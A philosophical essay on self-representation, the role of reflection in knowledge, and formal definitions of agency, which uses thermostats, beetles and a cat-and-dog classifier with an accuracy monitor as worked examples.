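Perry's later work explains this connection with the idea of a *self-notion*. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, defines it as a mental representation that holds only information a creature gains in ways that normally tell it about itself, such as feeling the position of its limbs. This information guides actions that normally affect the creature itself, such as eating or scratching. Before his discovery, Perry had a self-notion and a separate idea of the messy shopper. Afterwards the two were linked, so what he knew about the shopper could guide what he did with his own trolley.

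### Does a beetle represent itself?

Wotton uses Perry's idea to draw a conclusion from predictive processing, a theory on which organisms try to reduce the mismatch between what an internal model predicts and what their senses deliver. If I expect a mug on my desk and there isn't one, I can change my model or fetch a mug. Some mismatches are more informative than others. Movement in the bushes may come from a predator or from the wind, so the system gives more weight to signals it expects to be reliable. The standard version of the theory identifies attention with this weighting.

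Wotton then argues as follows:

1. Every predictive agent acts, and its actions depend on movements that it guides with information about its own body. It therefore has a self-notion, which counts as a self-model.
2. This self-model can be wrong, so it gives rise to prediction errors about the agent itself, for example about the position of a leg.
3. An agent that can attend gives more weight to reliable errors, including these.
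4. Whatever an agent attends to, it represents explicitly.
5. Therefore any predictive agent that can attend can explicitly represent itself as an agent.

If the theory covers beetles, a beetle that can attend can do this too. Most people would find that hard to accept. Wotton quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that a hermit crab's design ensures that it gets a shell, but that the crab doesn't represent itself as having one. The argument doesn't give a beetle thoughts like "I am a beetle", which may require language. It gives the beetle only one of the building blocks for them. Wotton sets out four possible responses:

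- keep the intuition that few animals represent themselves, and reject the theory of attention;
- keep the theory, and give up the intuition;
- keep both, and reject Perry's account of self-knowledge;
- keep all three, and deny that predictive processing applies to every organism.

Wotton tentatively favours the last response, that perhaps only some brains minimise prediction error, and only some of the time. Accepting this would give up the theory's wide scope, which is much of its appeal.

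The first response may help less than it seems to. Wotton counts information as explicit if it is physically present in the system, has a meaning there and can be decoded. He says predictions in the model's hierarchy meet these conditions because higher levels predict and interpret lower ones. But a prediction about a leg appears to meet them whether or not the beetle attends to the leg. If so, the beetle would have an explicit self-notion even if the theory of attention were false.

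The step from representing a leg to representing *oneself* is also open to doubt. Wotton considers a similar worry about Roombas, the robot vacuum cleaners. He replies that it doesn't matter whether they have self-notions, because his conclusion concerns explicit self-notions, which have to meet stricter conditions. But those conditions concern how a system stores and reads information, and they don't require it to mark the information as its own. The logging thermostat's record can meet them without being marked as the thermostat's own.

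Perry described how information can concern something without representing it. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), he imagines people who never leave or hear about anywhere beyond a place called Z-land. When they say "It's raining", they mean that it is raining in Z-land, but they need no name or idea for Z-land, because all their weather information comes from there and all their umbrellas are there too. A beetle may be in the same position with respect to itself. The signals from its legs always concern and guide its own legs, so it needs no symbol to distinguish it from other beetles. A trail of sugar, however, could come from anyone's trolley, so a shopper who follows one needs some way to represent that it comes from her own.

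## Arguments over whether knowing requires reflecting on one's own beliefs

A creature can represent the world correctly without a model of itself, but being correct is not always knowing, since a lucky guess is also correct. In 1985 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a harder case, in which a man named Norman is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought it irrational and irresponsible of Norman to accept this belief, because if he had reflected critically for a moment, he would have realized that he knew of no reliable way he could have found out.

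Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so they seem committed to saying that Norman's belief is justified, which many people find hard to accept. Norman has no view of how he came by his belief, and the dispute is over what such a view would add.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is a true belief produced by a competent process. *Reflective knowledge* adds an understanding of how the belief came about and how it fits with one's other beliefs. A driver who sees a red light and brakes has animal knowledge that the light is red. She has reflective knowledge if she also grasps that she is seeing it in good conditions and that her eyes can tell colours apart. This extra understanding only has to be animal knowledge, so Sosa doesn't need a third level to support the second.

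At first Sosa held that reflective knowledge is better justified because a belief backed by such understanding is generally more likely to be true. Later he relied more on an analogy with archery. A shot is *apt* if it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. A hunter also has to choose which shots to take. If she shoots at a distant deer in a high wind, she may hit it through skill and still have chosen badly. Likewise, a believer can be right through competence but have no idea whether the risk of error was acceptable.

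In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa allows that the assessment of risk can be unconscious, but he thinks some beliefs involve no such assessment. His example is a person with blindsight, who can answer correctly about objects he reports not seeing. If he doesn't know that he has this ability, his beliefs are knowledge of the lower grade at best. Norman appears to be in the same position.

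### Stepping back from an impulse to believe

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks reflection matters because it gives a person a decision to make. In *The Sources of Normativity*, a series of lectures from 1992, she imagines perceiving something and feeling a powerful impulse to believe it. Once she steps back and looks at the impulse, it no longer settles what she will believe, and she asks, "Shall I believe? Is this perception really a reason to believe?" She thinks other animals attend to the world but not to their own perceptions and desires, so they never ask whether a perception is a reason to believe.

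Suppose a straight stick looks bent because half of it is under water. An animal that sees it acts on how it looks. A person can notice both how the stick looks and that this inclines her to believe it is bent. Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, calls the gap between the look and the belief "reflective distance". To get from the look to the belief, the person has to endorse the look as a ground for believing. Korsgaard uses "reason" to mean a ground that someone has endorsed.

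Korsgaard argues that nobody can have private reasons of this kind:

1. To treat an experience as the perception of an object, I have to suppose that I would have the same experience if I came back tomorrow and nothing had changed.
2. Coming back tomorrow is only a change of position, so I also have to suppose that another perceiver with similar senses would have that experience from the same position.
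3. Therefore, if "I saw it" is a reason for me to believe something, it has to count as a reason for others too.

Korsgaard's argument doesn't depend on reflective people being right more often. She denies that introspection gives certain knowledge, and claims only that reflection makes us self-directing to a degree that other animals are not. Her account is less demanding than Davidson's, because she doesn't deny that animals have beliefs. But she says little about most of our beliefs, which we never stop to question. She writes that the mind needs a reason "at least as long as it reflects", and a driver who brakes for a red light usually hasn't reflected.

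### Reviewing one's own reasons

Tyler Burge, who attributes perception to bees and spiders, thinks that critical reasoning, which is guided by an assessment of reasons as reasons, requires knowledge of one's own mind. A detective can infer the butler's guilt from muddy boots without thinking about herself. But to review that inference critically, she has to know that she suspects him because of the boots.

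In "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996), Burge argues that because we need such judgments, we have a right to them. Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Critical reasoning requires judgments about one's own thoughts.
2. Critical reasoning is a way of operating in accordance with the norms of reason.
3. We are entitled to whatever judgments we need in order to operate in that way.
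4. Therefore we are entitled to judgments about our own thoughts.

An entitlement, in Burge's sense, is a warrant that a person can have without being able to state it. Some judgments about oneself don't need Burge's argument, because making the judgment makes it true. Anyone who thinks "I am now entertaining the thought that water is wet" is thereby entertaining it, much as Ismael's computer could not go wrong when asked whether its answer would be "yes". Burge's argument is meant to cover all other self-knowledge, which is most of it.

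Burge adds that the judgments used in critical reasoning can't be wrong through bad luck alone. A hidden lamp can fool a visual system that is working perfectly, but people can be mistaken about their own reasons only if their abilities malfunction or are misused. He thinks critical reasoning would otherwise lose its force. When the detective finds that her evidence against the butler is poor, she immediately has a reason to reconsider. If she had only observed her belief from outside, as she might observe a colleague's, she would first need assurance that she had observed it correctly.

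Larkin objects that Burge's argument proves too much. Suppose I judge that I believe there is a table in front of me, and I use that judgment in critical reasoning. If the judgment must be true to play its part, I must believe there is a table. That belief is then necessary for my critical reasoning, so step 3 entitles me to it even if I haven't looked at the table. Burge could reply by restricting step 3 to the judgments that do the reviewing. A belief must exist to be reviewed, but reviewing it would be pointless if its existence were enough to warrant it.

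A more serious difficulty is that needing something doesn't guarantee having it. I may be obliged to return a lost wallet without knowing where the owner lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* makes a related point against all views that base self-knowledge on agency. I know where my dog is only if my belief depends on where the dog is. An account of our control over our beliefs still has to explain how we get information about them.

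Burge's argument, even if it works, applies only to one sophisticated kind of reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that having a reason requires neither reflection nor understanding, and that some animals probably have reasons for some of their perceptual beliefs.

### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Gareth Evans remarked that if someone asks whether I believe there will be a third world war, I think about world affairs and don't examine myself. Richard Moran builds an account of epistemic agency on this observation. His *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question about one's own mind. A theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", calls for a discovery, while a deliberative question, such as "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?", calls for a decision about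 what to think. I answer the deliberative question by considering the traffic. In doing so I take responsibility for my belief, and I can then state it without gathering evidence about myself.

Moran defends this way of knowing one's mind by arguing that we could not think rationally unless we had a right to assume that our reasons shape our beliefs. Given that right, someone who concludes from the traffic that she will be late can assume that she believes she will be late.

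Nishi Shah and David Velleman object that considering the question may create a new belief when the aim was to report an old one. In *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, Moya (2006) argues that Moran's account faces circularity or a regress even for beliefs that people form by deliberating, and that it deals poorly with other beliefs. Many people, for example, have believed since childhood that whales are mammals without ever deliberating about it.

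The philosopher Alex Byrne accepts Evans's observation but explains it without appealing to agency. He thinks we follow a simple rule that takes us from "It is snowing" to "I believe that it is snowing". The conclusion is always true, because we only start from "It is snowing" if we already believe it. A machine could do something similar. For example, a classifier could sort 100 photographs into cats and dogs and print "I classify this as a cat" or "I classify this as a dog" under each. If 20 of its verdicts are wrong, all 100 reports can still be right, because each is only about how the classifier labelled the photograph, not whether the label is correct.

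People sometimes need both kinds of information. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat whether he will gamble tonight as his to decide, or he can predict it from his record. He is unrealistic about himself if he considers only his resolution, but he avoids responsibility for what he does if he considers only his record. Similarly, someone might look at the traffic and conclude that she will be on time, when she has reached that conclusion ten times this month and been late for nine. She needs to consider both the traffic, which is evidence about the journey, and her record, which is evidence about her judgment.

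### Kornblith's regress

Hilary Kornblith is the best-known critic of the idea that knowledge depends on reflection. He develops his case in *On Reflection* (2012) and returns to it in a later lecture. Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, imagines having excellent evidence that the President is in New York. The newspapers have announced the visit, and he has watched the motorcade go down Fifth Avenue. To satisfy BonJour, he stops to reflect and concludes that his evidence is good. The trouble is as follows:

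1. Suppose that a belief is justified only if the believer has reflected on it.
2. Reflecting on a belief produces a further belief, that the evidence for the first one is good.
3. The first belief now rests on the further belief, so it is justified only if the further belief is.
4. By step 1, the further belief is justified only if the believer has reflected on it too, which produces another belief, and so on.
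5. Nobody can complete this series, so no belief is ever justified.

Kornblith concludes that we should reject the requirement in step 1. He finds the same flaw in Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will. Frankfurt holds that my desire for cake is fully my own only if I endorse it with a higher-order desire, but that higher-order desire would need to be endorsed too.

The regress defeats any requirement that people actually reflect on every belief, but few of the views above impose one. Sosa lets unreflective beliefs count as knowledge, and his second level requires only animal knowledge. Burge requires self-knowledge only for critical reasoning. Korsgaard raises the regress herself when she asks what ends reflection. She answers that it ends in principles that are part of what reasoning is, such as those we need to form a unified picture of the world. We follow such a principle without first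 having to find a reason for it. A critic can still ask how a person knows that she has applied the principle correctly, but on Korsgaard's account the person needs to settle this only if she stops to ask it herself.

A weaker requirement is that a belief is justified only if it *would* survive reflection. This also avoids the regress, because nobody has to complete an infinite series of checks. Norman's belief fails this test because on reflection he would find no evidence for it, and the belief about the motorcade passes. But the value of passing depends on how good people are at reflecting.

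### Reflection as one more way of forming beliefs

Kornblith's second argument is that reflection is a mental process like any other, with its own faults. We can hold only a few items in mind at once, and we recall some because they are recent or vivid, whether or not they are good evidence. We also recall evidence for what we already believe more easily than evidence against it. Reflection therefore tends to make us more confident without making us more accurate. It may be least reliable when we most need it, because people reconstruct how they reached a belief by assuming that they reached it rationally. Kornblith supports this conclusion with experiments in which people sincerely justify choices they never made.

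According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, Kornblith accuses his opponents of believing in "second-order magic", the idea that thoughts about thoughts have powers that other thoughts lack. He thinks reflection sometimes helps and sometimes harms, and that only experiments can show which.

More recently he has gone further, arguing that human thinking is nothing like the step-by-step argument we seem to experience when we deliberate. Checking whether a few hundred claims are consistent can take longer than the universe will last, so he concludes that no mind could revise its beliefs by tracing the logical relations among all of them. A table of every combination of true and false for 300 claims would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, but building one is the slowest method. Computer programs routinely check much larger sets of claims by exploiting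 their structure, though some sets remain very hard. A mind could also check a few beliefs at a time and miss some inconsistencies, as people evidently do. The argument rules out a perfect reasoner who checks everything, but it doesn't show that a person deliberating about the traffic is mistaken about what she is doing.

### A classifier with a monitor

We can test both sides with the cat-and-dog classifier, which gets 80 of its 100 photographs right. Suppose an engineer adds a monitor that flags doubtful verdicts, and the system answers only when the monitor raises no flag. The table compares several monitors.

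| Monitor | Errors flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 80) | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Informative | 15 | 8 | 77 | 72 (93.5%) |
| Blind | 5 | 20 | 75 | 60 (80%) |
| Biased | 1 | 20 | 79 | 60 (75.9%) |

The informative monitor raises accuracy from 80 to 93.5 per cent but leaves 23 photographs unanswered. The blind monitor flags a quarter of the errors and a quarter of the right answers. It leaves 25 photographs unanswered and does not improve accuracy, because its flags carry no information about which verdicts are wrong. The biased monitor lowers accuracy because it flags right answers at a higher rate than errors.

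A monitor raises the proportion of accepted answers that are right exactly when it flags a larger share of the errors than of the right answers. Before monitoring, the odds that an answer is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The informative monitor keeps 90 per cent of the right answers and 25 per cent of the errors, which multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, and raises them to 14.4 to 1.

A monitor can make the answers a system accepts more accurate even if it is less reliable than the classifier it checks. Suppose the classifier gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the monitor flags 10 of the 20 errors and 20 of the 80 right answers. Two thirds of its flags are false alarms, and it judges only 70 answers correctly, fewer than the 80 it would get by approving everything. Yet 60 of the 70 answers it accepts are right, which raises accuracy from 80 to 85.7 per cent. A check can therefore help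 even if nothing has checked it. Kornblith's regress defeats the demand that every check be justified by a further one, but it is no objection to checking.

The table gives Kornblith more support on his second argument. Sosa's early claim that reflection generally improves our chances of being right holds for people whose doubts resemble the informative monitor, but not for people who doubt their true beliefs as often as their false ones. We can't tell from the idea of reflection alone which kind of people we are. The improvement also doesn't depend on having a second level, since a better classifier with no monitor could get 94 of the 100 photographs right and answer all of them.

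However, the evidence that people invent explanations of their own choices doesn't settle the matter in Kornblith's favour. Someone can be wrong about *why* she holds a belief but still tend to doubt her false beliefs more than her true ones. A wine taster might give a fanciful account of how she recognises a vintage but hesitate mainly when she is about to get one wrong. To find out whether her hesitation is informative, we would need to compare it with her errors, as the table does, and not with the true causes of her judgments.

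### Monitoring without concepts

The informative monitor could work simply, without any concept of a verdict, an error or itself. Suppose the classifier gives each photograph one score for "cat" and another for "dog" and chooses the higher. If its errors occur mostly when the scores are close, a monitor that flags close scores will catch many of them.

Proust holds that minds can monitor their own activity without concepts such as belief. When someone asks me for the capital of Mongolia, I may feel that I know it before the name comes to me. That feeling leads me to keep searching my memory, while a different feeling would lead me to look the name up. In Proust's view, such feelings respond to features of the mental activity, such as how quickly or easily it proceeds. They evaluate the activity and guide what I do next, but they don't involve the thought "I have a belief about Mongolia".

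Proust agrees with Sosa that a thinker can gain from grasping its own competence, and she shows one form this grasp could take without conscious thought. She also agrees with Kornblith that ordinary processes produce this grasp. Her position avoids the regress because a feeling of uncertainty can guide a search without first becoming a belief that needs its own justification.

A feeling that something is wrong cannot supply critical reasoning in Burge's sense, because it doesn't identify which reason is at fault. The detective may feel uneasy about the butler, but to discover that the muddy boots prove nothing, she has to represent them as her reason for suspecting him. The simpler signals also may not be about the system itself. Close scores for "cat" and "dog" may indicate that the classifier is likely to err, or only that the photograph looks like both animals. The difference may not matter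 for improving accuracy, but only the first is self-monitoring.

### Accuracy and responsibility

Ambardekar (2024) observes that Kornblith thinks reliability alone determines epistemic value. If that is right, the table contains everything worth knowing about a monitor, but Norman's case suggests that the table leaves something out.

Suppose Norman also feels uneasy after 15 of every 20 mistaken visions and 8 of every 80 correct ones. He ignores the visions that make him uneasy and believes the others. If 80 per cent of his visions are correct, 93.5 per cent of those he believes will be true. He also monitors his own thinking by Proust's standard. But he has no more evidence that his unease is reliable than he had that his visions were. BonJour would find him as irresponsible as before, with some justification, because Norman could not tell a friend why he believed any of his visions.

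The classifier raises a similar doubt. If a human inspector flagged the same 23 photographs, the remaining answers would be just as accurate, and we would credit the inspector with the improvement. It isn't obvious that the machine deserves that credit when it runs the same test itself. But whoever built the monitor doesn't necessarily deserve all the credit either, since we credit people with what they remember and see even though evolution shaped their memory and eyesight.

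People can also be responsible for beliefs they haven't reflected on. A driver who believes nobody is behind her and reverses without looking is to blame for that belief, even though she never thought about it, because she could have looked in the mirror. This suggests that responsibility depends on having the ability to respond to reasons, whether or not the person uses it on a given occasion.

Kornblith would ask why a creature controlled by its beliefs and desires should gain control of itself by acquiring more mental states. Moran's account offers an answer based on responsibility for one's beliefs, rather than on the number of mental states or any special power of second-order states. If a passenger asks the driver why she thinks the road is clear, it is up to her to answer, and she does so by looking at the road. She is responsible for defending the belief or giving it up. She needs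 some grasp of what she believes to recognise that the question is about it, but she doesn't need an accurate theory of how she came to believe it. Keeling, in work described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes people's invented explanations as a sign that they feel obliged to know their reasons.

Giving reasons to others may also explain how reflection can be valuable if people are poor at correcting themselves. Science seems to depend on intense reflection, which is awkward for Kornblith. According to the BJPS Review of Books' *Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology*, he now replies that reflection helps to produce knowledge without making individuals better knowers. When a scientist publishes her reasons, her rivals can find a flaw that she might never see. They then act as the informative monitor, though it is still up to her to withdraw the claim.

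## Definitions of agency with and without a self-model

Only an agent can deserve credit for its beliefs, so whether a monitor or its builder deserves the credit depends partly on what an agent is. Researchers have proposed formal definitions that apply to thermostats, bacteria and people. Most don't require a self-model, and "self" has different meanings in those that do.

### Agents as transducers with memory

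Philosophers contrast transducing a signal with representing something. In computational mechanics, which studies how physical systems store and process information, a transducer is anything that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, whether or not it represents anything, so a person is a transducer too. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) describes a cognitive agent as a transducer with memory that uses an internal model of its environment to interpret what it observes. Crutchfield and Jurgens grant that this kind of cognition falls short of an animal's.

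The model assigns two histories to the same agent state if they lead to the same predictions. Suppose a boiler must rest for at least a minute after each minute of firing, and otherwise has a one-half chance of firing each minute. An agent watching it needs only two states, "just fired" and "ready", and in the long run the boiler is ready two thirds of the time.

Crutchfield and Jurgens distinguish how surprising an observation is from how much it means to the agent. An observation with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise. Its degree of meaning comes from the same formula, but *p* is now the long-run probability of the state that the observation puts the agent in. The boiler has the same structure as one of their examples and gives these values:

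| State before | Observation | Surprise (bits) | Degree of meaning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Boiler fires | 1 | 1.58 |
| Ready | Boiler rests | 1 | 0.58 |
| Just fired | Boiler rests | 0 | 0.58 |
| Just fired | Boiler fires | infinite | 0 |

The last case is impossible under the model. If it happens anyway, the agent returns to its starting state, in which it has no information about the boiler, so the observation has no meaning for it. The average degree of meaning is about 0.92 bits. Crutchfield and Jurgens prove that this average always equals the amount of information the model's states store. A model of a coin needs only one state, so tosses have no meaning even though each one is surprising.

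Surprise here measures only improbability, whereas Davidson thought surprise required recognising that a belief was false. The definition also doesn't require a self-model. The agent takes no actions, and it starts with a fixed model that covers only its environment.

### Rules that change with use

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input *I* into an output *R*:

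- **Class I** systems have no memory. They scale the input and add noise, so *R* = *αI* + noise, and anyone who knows *α* can work back from the output to the input.
- **Class II** systems apply a fixed rule *T*, so *R* = *T*(*I*) + noise. The rule can draw on memory and can discard information.
- **Class III** systems have a rule that changes with their own past outputs. After each output, a further rule *G* uses the current *T* and *R* to produce the next *T*.

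The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

The paper puts the classical on/off thermostat in Class I but lists the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is the same device, in Class II. The equations fit Class II better. Nobody can work out the input from the command "heat on", because the command is the same whether the room is at 12 degrees or 16. With McCarthy's thermostat, the heating may also be either on or off at the set temperature, depending on which of its two limits the room last reached. The paper treats this dependence on the past as a sign of memory. The paper's simulated thermostat has neither feature, because a timer switches it between two settings regardless of its input.

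The logging thermostat belongs in Class II because it applies a fixed rule to the current reading and its last command. The self-checking thermostat seems to belong in Class III. When its calls for heat have no effect, it may switch to a different sensor, which changes how it turns readings into commands.

However, a sceptic can describe the self-checking thermostat as applying one fixed rule to a longer history, which would put it back in Class II. The same redescription works for any Class III system whose *G* is fixed. The paper's Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. Its Class III example is a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity, using running averages of its own activity. Both devices follow fixed equations in which some quantities change, but the paper counts the changing resistance as memory and the changing sensitivity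 as a change of rule. This is reasonable, because the sensitivity changes more slowly, but someone has to decide where memory ends and a change of rule begins. That is awkward for a paper that rejects observer-dependent accounts of agency because they make agency a matter of perspective.

The running averages are a self-model in the minimal sense, but Class III doesn't require a self-model. Brake pads, for example, adapt in the paper's sense without representing anything, because they wear down a little each time they slow a car, and so their past activity changes how they respond to the pedal.

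### Agency as an interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we take the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. An observer considers two kinds of description. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* pursues a goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule:

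P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

On this approach a thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system, which would not count as an agent on the three-class scale.

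The test of the calculation used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were tables that gave the next move for each combination of the last move and what lay ahead. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. A roundabout route of 66 steps, where 36 would have been enough, still gave odds of nearly 100,000 to one for an agent.

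In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the observer considers only agents with a single fixed goal, the results imply odds of about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If the observer allows agents to change goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent. The triangle's path is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers.

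A record of a system's own actions does not count towards its agency in this test. Every device's table uses the last move as an input, much as the logging thermostat uses its last command.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which goals and beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to a system. They pair the system with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a "success" signal, which the system cannot see. The observer may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and seeking success there if no other behaviour would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once.

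They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, and that a system is deterministic exactly when its behaviour is the single best behaviour for some imagined environment. We can find an interpretation for a deterministic system by imagining an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. We could say that a doorbell "believes" it will lose everything if it ever fails to ring when pressed. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that their work calls into question whether observers can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

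A defender of Orseau and colleagues could reply that the doorbell's supposed goal just repeats its behaviour, so describing the doorbell by that goal is no simpler than describing it mechanically. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such interpretations are rarely, if ever, useful, but their framework includes no way to rank interpretations.

Another of their results bears more directly on knowledge. Suppose a system needs only one success. Its first move has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, and it must then choose between two levers without knowing whether that move succeeded. Lever A brings a second success if the first move succeeded, and lever B brings a first success if it failed. The system should pull lever B, because it will then have at least one success either way.

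An observer can interpret this choice in two ways. One is that the system is certain it failed, although failure is only 10 per cent likely. This belief follows from McGregor and colleagues' updating rule, which takes account of the system's observations but also assumes that it has not yet succeeded. The other is that the system is 90 per cent confident it succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding again. Both interpretations fit its behaviour perfectly, but only the second gives it beliefs that match the evidence. Knowing that the system acts optimally is therefore not enough to determine whether it is an epistemic agent.

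A record of one's own actions can matter even in this framework. For example, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses both. Her best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets her home one time in four. If she could remember whether she had passed an exit, she would get home every time. McGregor and colleagues show that their updating rule fails in a version of the forgetful driver's problem.

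### What a good regulator has to model

In the title of a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but their theorem covered only some regulators. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves a version for all regulators by changing what it means to have a model.

The theorem concerns a regulator and its environment, each with a set of possible states. An observer decides which combinations of their states are good. The regulator is good if there is a collection of good combinations that the pair never leaves once in it.

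Suppose a room warms by one degree each minute while the heating is on and cools by one degree each minute while it is off. A thermostat turns the heating off when the reading reaches 21 and on when it falls to 19, and the observer wants the room to stay between those temperatures. If the pair starts in any of these combinations, it will always be in one of them:

- The heating is on and the room is at 19 or 20.
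- The heating is off and the room is at 20 or 21.

We can get the thermostat's "beliefs" from this list. When the heating is on, the observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20, and when the heating is off, as believing that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change sensibly in response to evidence. If the room was at 19 or 20 and the heating was on, the room must now be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat then reads 21, the room must be at 21, but the reading also turns the heating off, so the new belief is only "20 or 21". This belief is true but less precise than the evidence allows. The theorem allows a regulator to lose details in this way.

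The proof shows that this always works. The pair never leaves the collection if and only if the attributed beliefs update consistently.

The observer can also define "good" in terms of the regulator's own state. For example, a lizard regulates itself by moving between sun and shade to keep its body temperature within limits. The theorem still applies, and the paper draws the informal corollary that any good regulator of itself must have a model of its *environment*. An observer could interpret the lizard's internal states as beliefs about where it is warm. But the theorem only supports attributing beliefs about the environment, so it gives no reason to think that a system needs a model of itself to regulate itself.

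The model can also be trivial. The theorem applies to a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, but also to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a "belief" about the door that never changes. Having a model in this sense is therefore not enough to make something a knower.

### Definitions that require self-reference

Horibe and Suzuki want a definition that depends on how a system works as well as how an observer interprets it. They require a self-referential loop with two parts. In *internal coarse-graining*, the system compresses its many small-scale states into a few large-scale variables. In *downward causation*, those variables constrain what the small-scale parts do next. In a bacterium, for example, biochemical networks compress many molecular events into the level of one signalling protein, which controls the bacterium's flagella.

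They also require that the system generate its own constraints instead of receiving them from a designer. They apply their definition as follows:

| System | Compresses its own states | Compressed states constrain it | Generates its own constraints | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine governor | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Neural network that compresses data | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
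| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximally |

The self-checking thermostat would probably get the same answers as the language model. It compresses three hours of readings into the state "sensor faulty" and uses that state to choose a sensor, but an engineer designed the whole arrangement.

The language model and the bacterium both have the self-referential loop, but they differ in where their constraints come from. One of Horibe and Suzuki's main examples complicates this distinction. The bacterium *E. coli* responds to rising temperature, which usually precedes a loss of oxygen, by turning down the genes it uses for respiration. When experimenters reversed the usual link between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. But that change came from natural selection over many generations,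 not from any single bacterium. If selection can shape a bacterium without making its constraints external, we need a reason why training a network is different. Horibe and Suzuki's reason is that the bacterium's organisation sustains its own metabolism, while a network serves objectives that people chose. Self-reference doesn't explain this difference in whose goals a system serves.

Bennett also makes self-reference central, but does so by defining three orders of self. A first-order self lets a system distinguish what it did from what it only observed. A second-order self is the system's model of how an audience models it. A third-order self adds another round of this mutual modelling, which Bennett argues lets a system make commitments that others can trust.

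The case for the first order is strong. Bennett proves that if a system can do better by responding differently to the same event depending on whether it caused the event, then its internal state must differ between the two cases. For example, a thermostat beside a radiator misreads the room's temperature unless it accounts for whether its own heating has warmed the sensor.

For the second order, Bennett imagines a speaker who must send a listener a yes or no. The listener either takes messages literally or reverses them, and the speaker doesn't know which. Without feedback, the speaker can succeed no more than half the time. If the speaker can first send one test message and see how the listener reads it, the speaker is certain to succeed. In a simulation with more symbols, two well-chosen test messages raised the success rate from about 19 to 93 per cent.

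A third simulation concerned trust. In the basic version, promises that cost nothing produced no trust. When the system could pay to rule out exploiting its partner, the partner trusted it in 44 per cent of cases over one round and 95 per cent over five.

Bennett concludes that these successes require second-order and third-order selves, but much simpler mechanisms could produce them. A short program could send a test message and, if it came back reversed, reverse everything it sent afterwards. The program would not need to model how its audience models it, since it would correct for a cable with crossed wires in the same way. A safe with a time lock models no one, yet it commits its owner to leaving the money alone until morning. The simulations show that it helps to test one's audience and to limit one's own future options, but not that a system needs nested models to do either.

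### Self-models in theories of consciousness

Bennett also argues that these selves are necessary for consciousness like ours, but does not claim that they are sufficient for experience. Several theories of consciousness give self-modelling a central role, though they disagree about what the model has to represent. On higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, a mental state is conscious when the person has another state that represents her as being in it. This raises the question of what happens when the second state represents a pain that isn't there. Self-representational theories, such as Uriah Kriegel's, hold that a conscious state represents itself, so they don't need a separate second state. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, and that this model leads people to believe they have an inner awareness.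 Other theories don't require a self-model. Global workspace theories, for example, tie consciousness to making information widely available within a system.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combine 13 stances on consciousness in one statistical model rather than choosing between them. The stances range from scientific theories to informal views, such as looking for systems that seem like people. The model uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon compounds, as evidence for 20 more general features.

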